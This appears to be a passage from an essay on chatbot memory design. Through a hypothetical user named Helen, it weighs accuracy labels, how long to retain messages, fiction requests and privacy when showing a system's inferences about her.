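People who hold any of the four views have reason to want much of Helen's system: labels that separate her statements from guesses, a rule against saving the chatbot's inventions as facts, a clarifying question before an ambiguous story, and corrections that last. These steps protect accuracy while still letting Helen ask for fiction, and they don't require the system to learn much more about her.

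People who want a chatbot's claims grounded in evidence would keep Helen's original messages so that a checker can consult them, but people who want chatbots to remember less would rather delete them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the few sentences behind each memory and let the rest of the conversation expire. For the propranolol, the system would keep Helen's request for refill reminders and little else.

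The fitness check causes a similar conflict, because it needs a record of what Helen wants left out. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a subject but doesn't delete the original source. Detecting distress also requires some memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI says that even with memory off, ChatGPT may make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. That exception could help someone like Lines, who had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis, though people who want less stored might object to it.

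Supporters of permitted invention would turn off most of the claim check when Helen asks for a pirate story. People who demand evidence can agree to that, as long as the system labels the story as fiction and saves none of it as fact. The two groups would still disagree about a realistic story set in Helen's own year. Marking each invented sentence would protect her if she rereads the story in two years, but it would spoil the fiction she asked for.

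Finally, showing Helen everything can conflict with sparing her feelings. If the system displays its guess that she has anxiety, she can correct it, but she also has to read it. People who share Meyer's concerns would prefer that the system never made the guess. They have a good case when the guess is about health, because a reminder to refill a prescription works just as well without a diagnosis.
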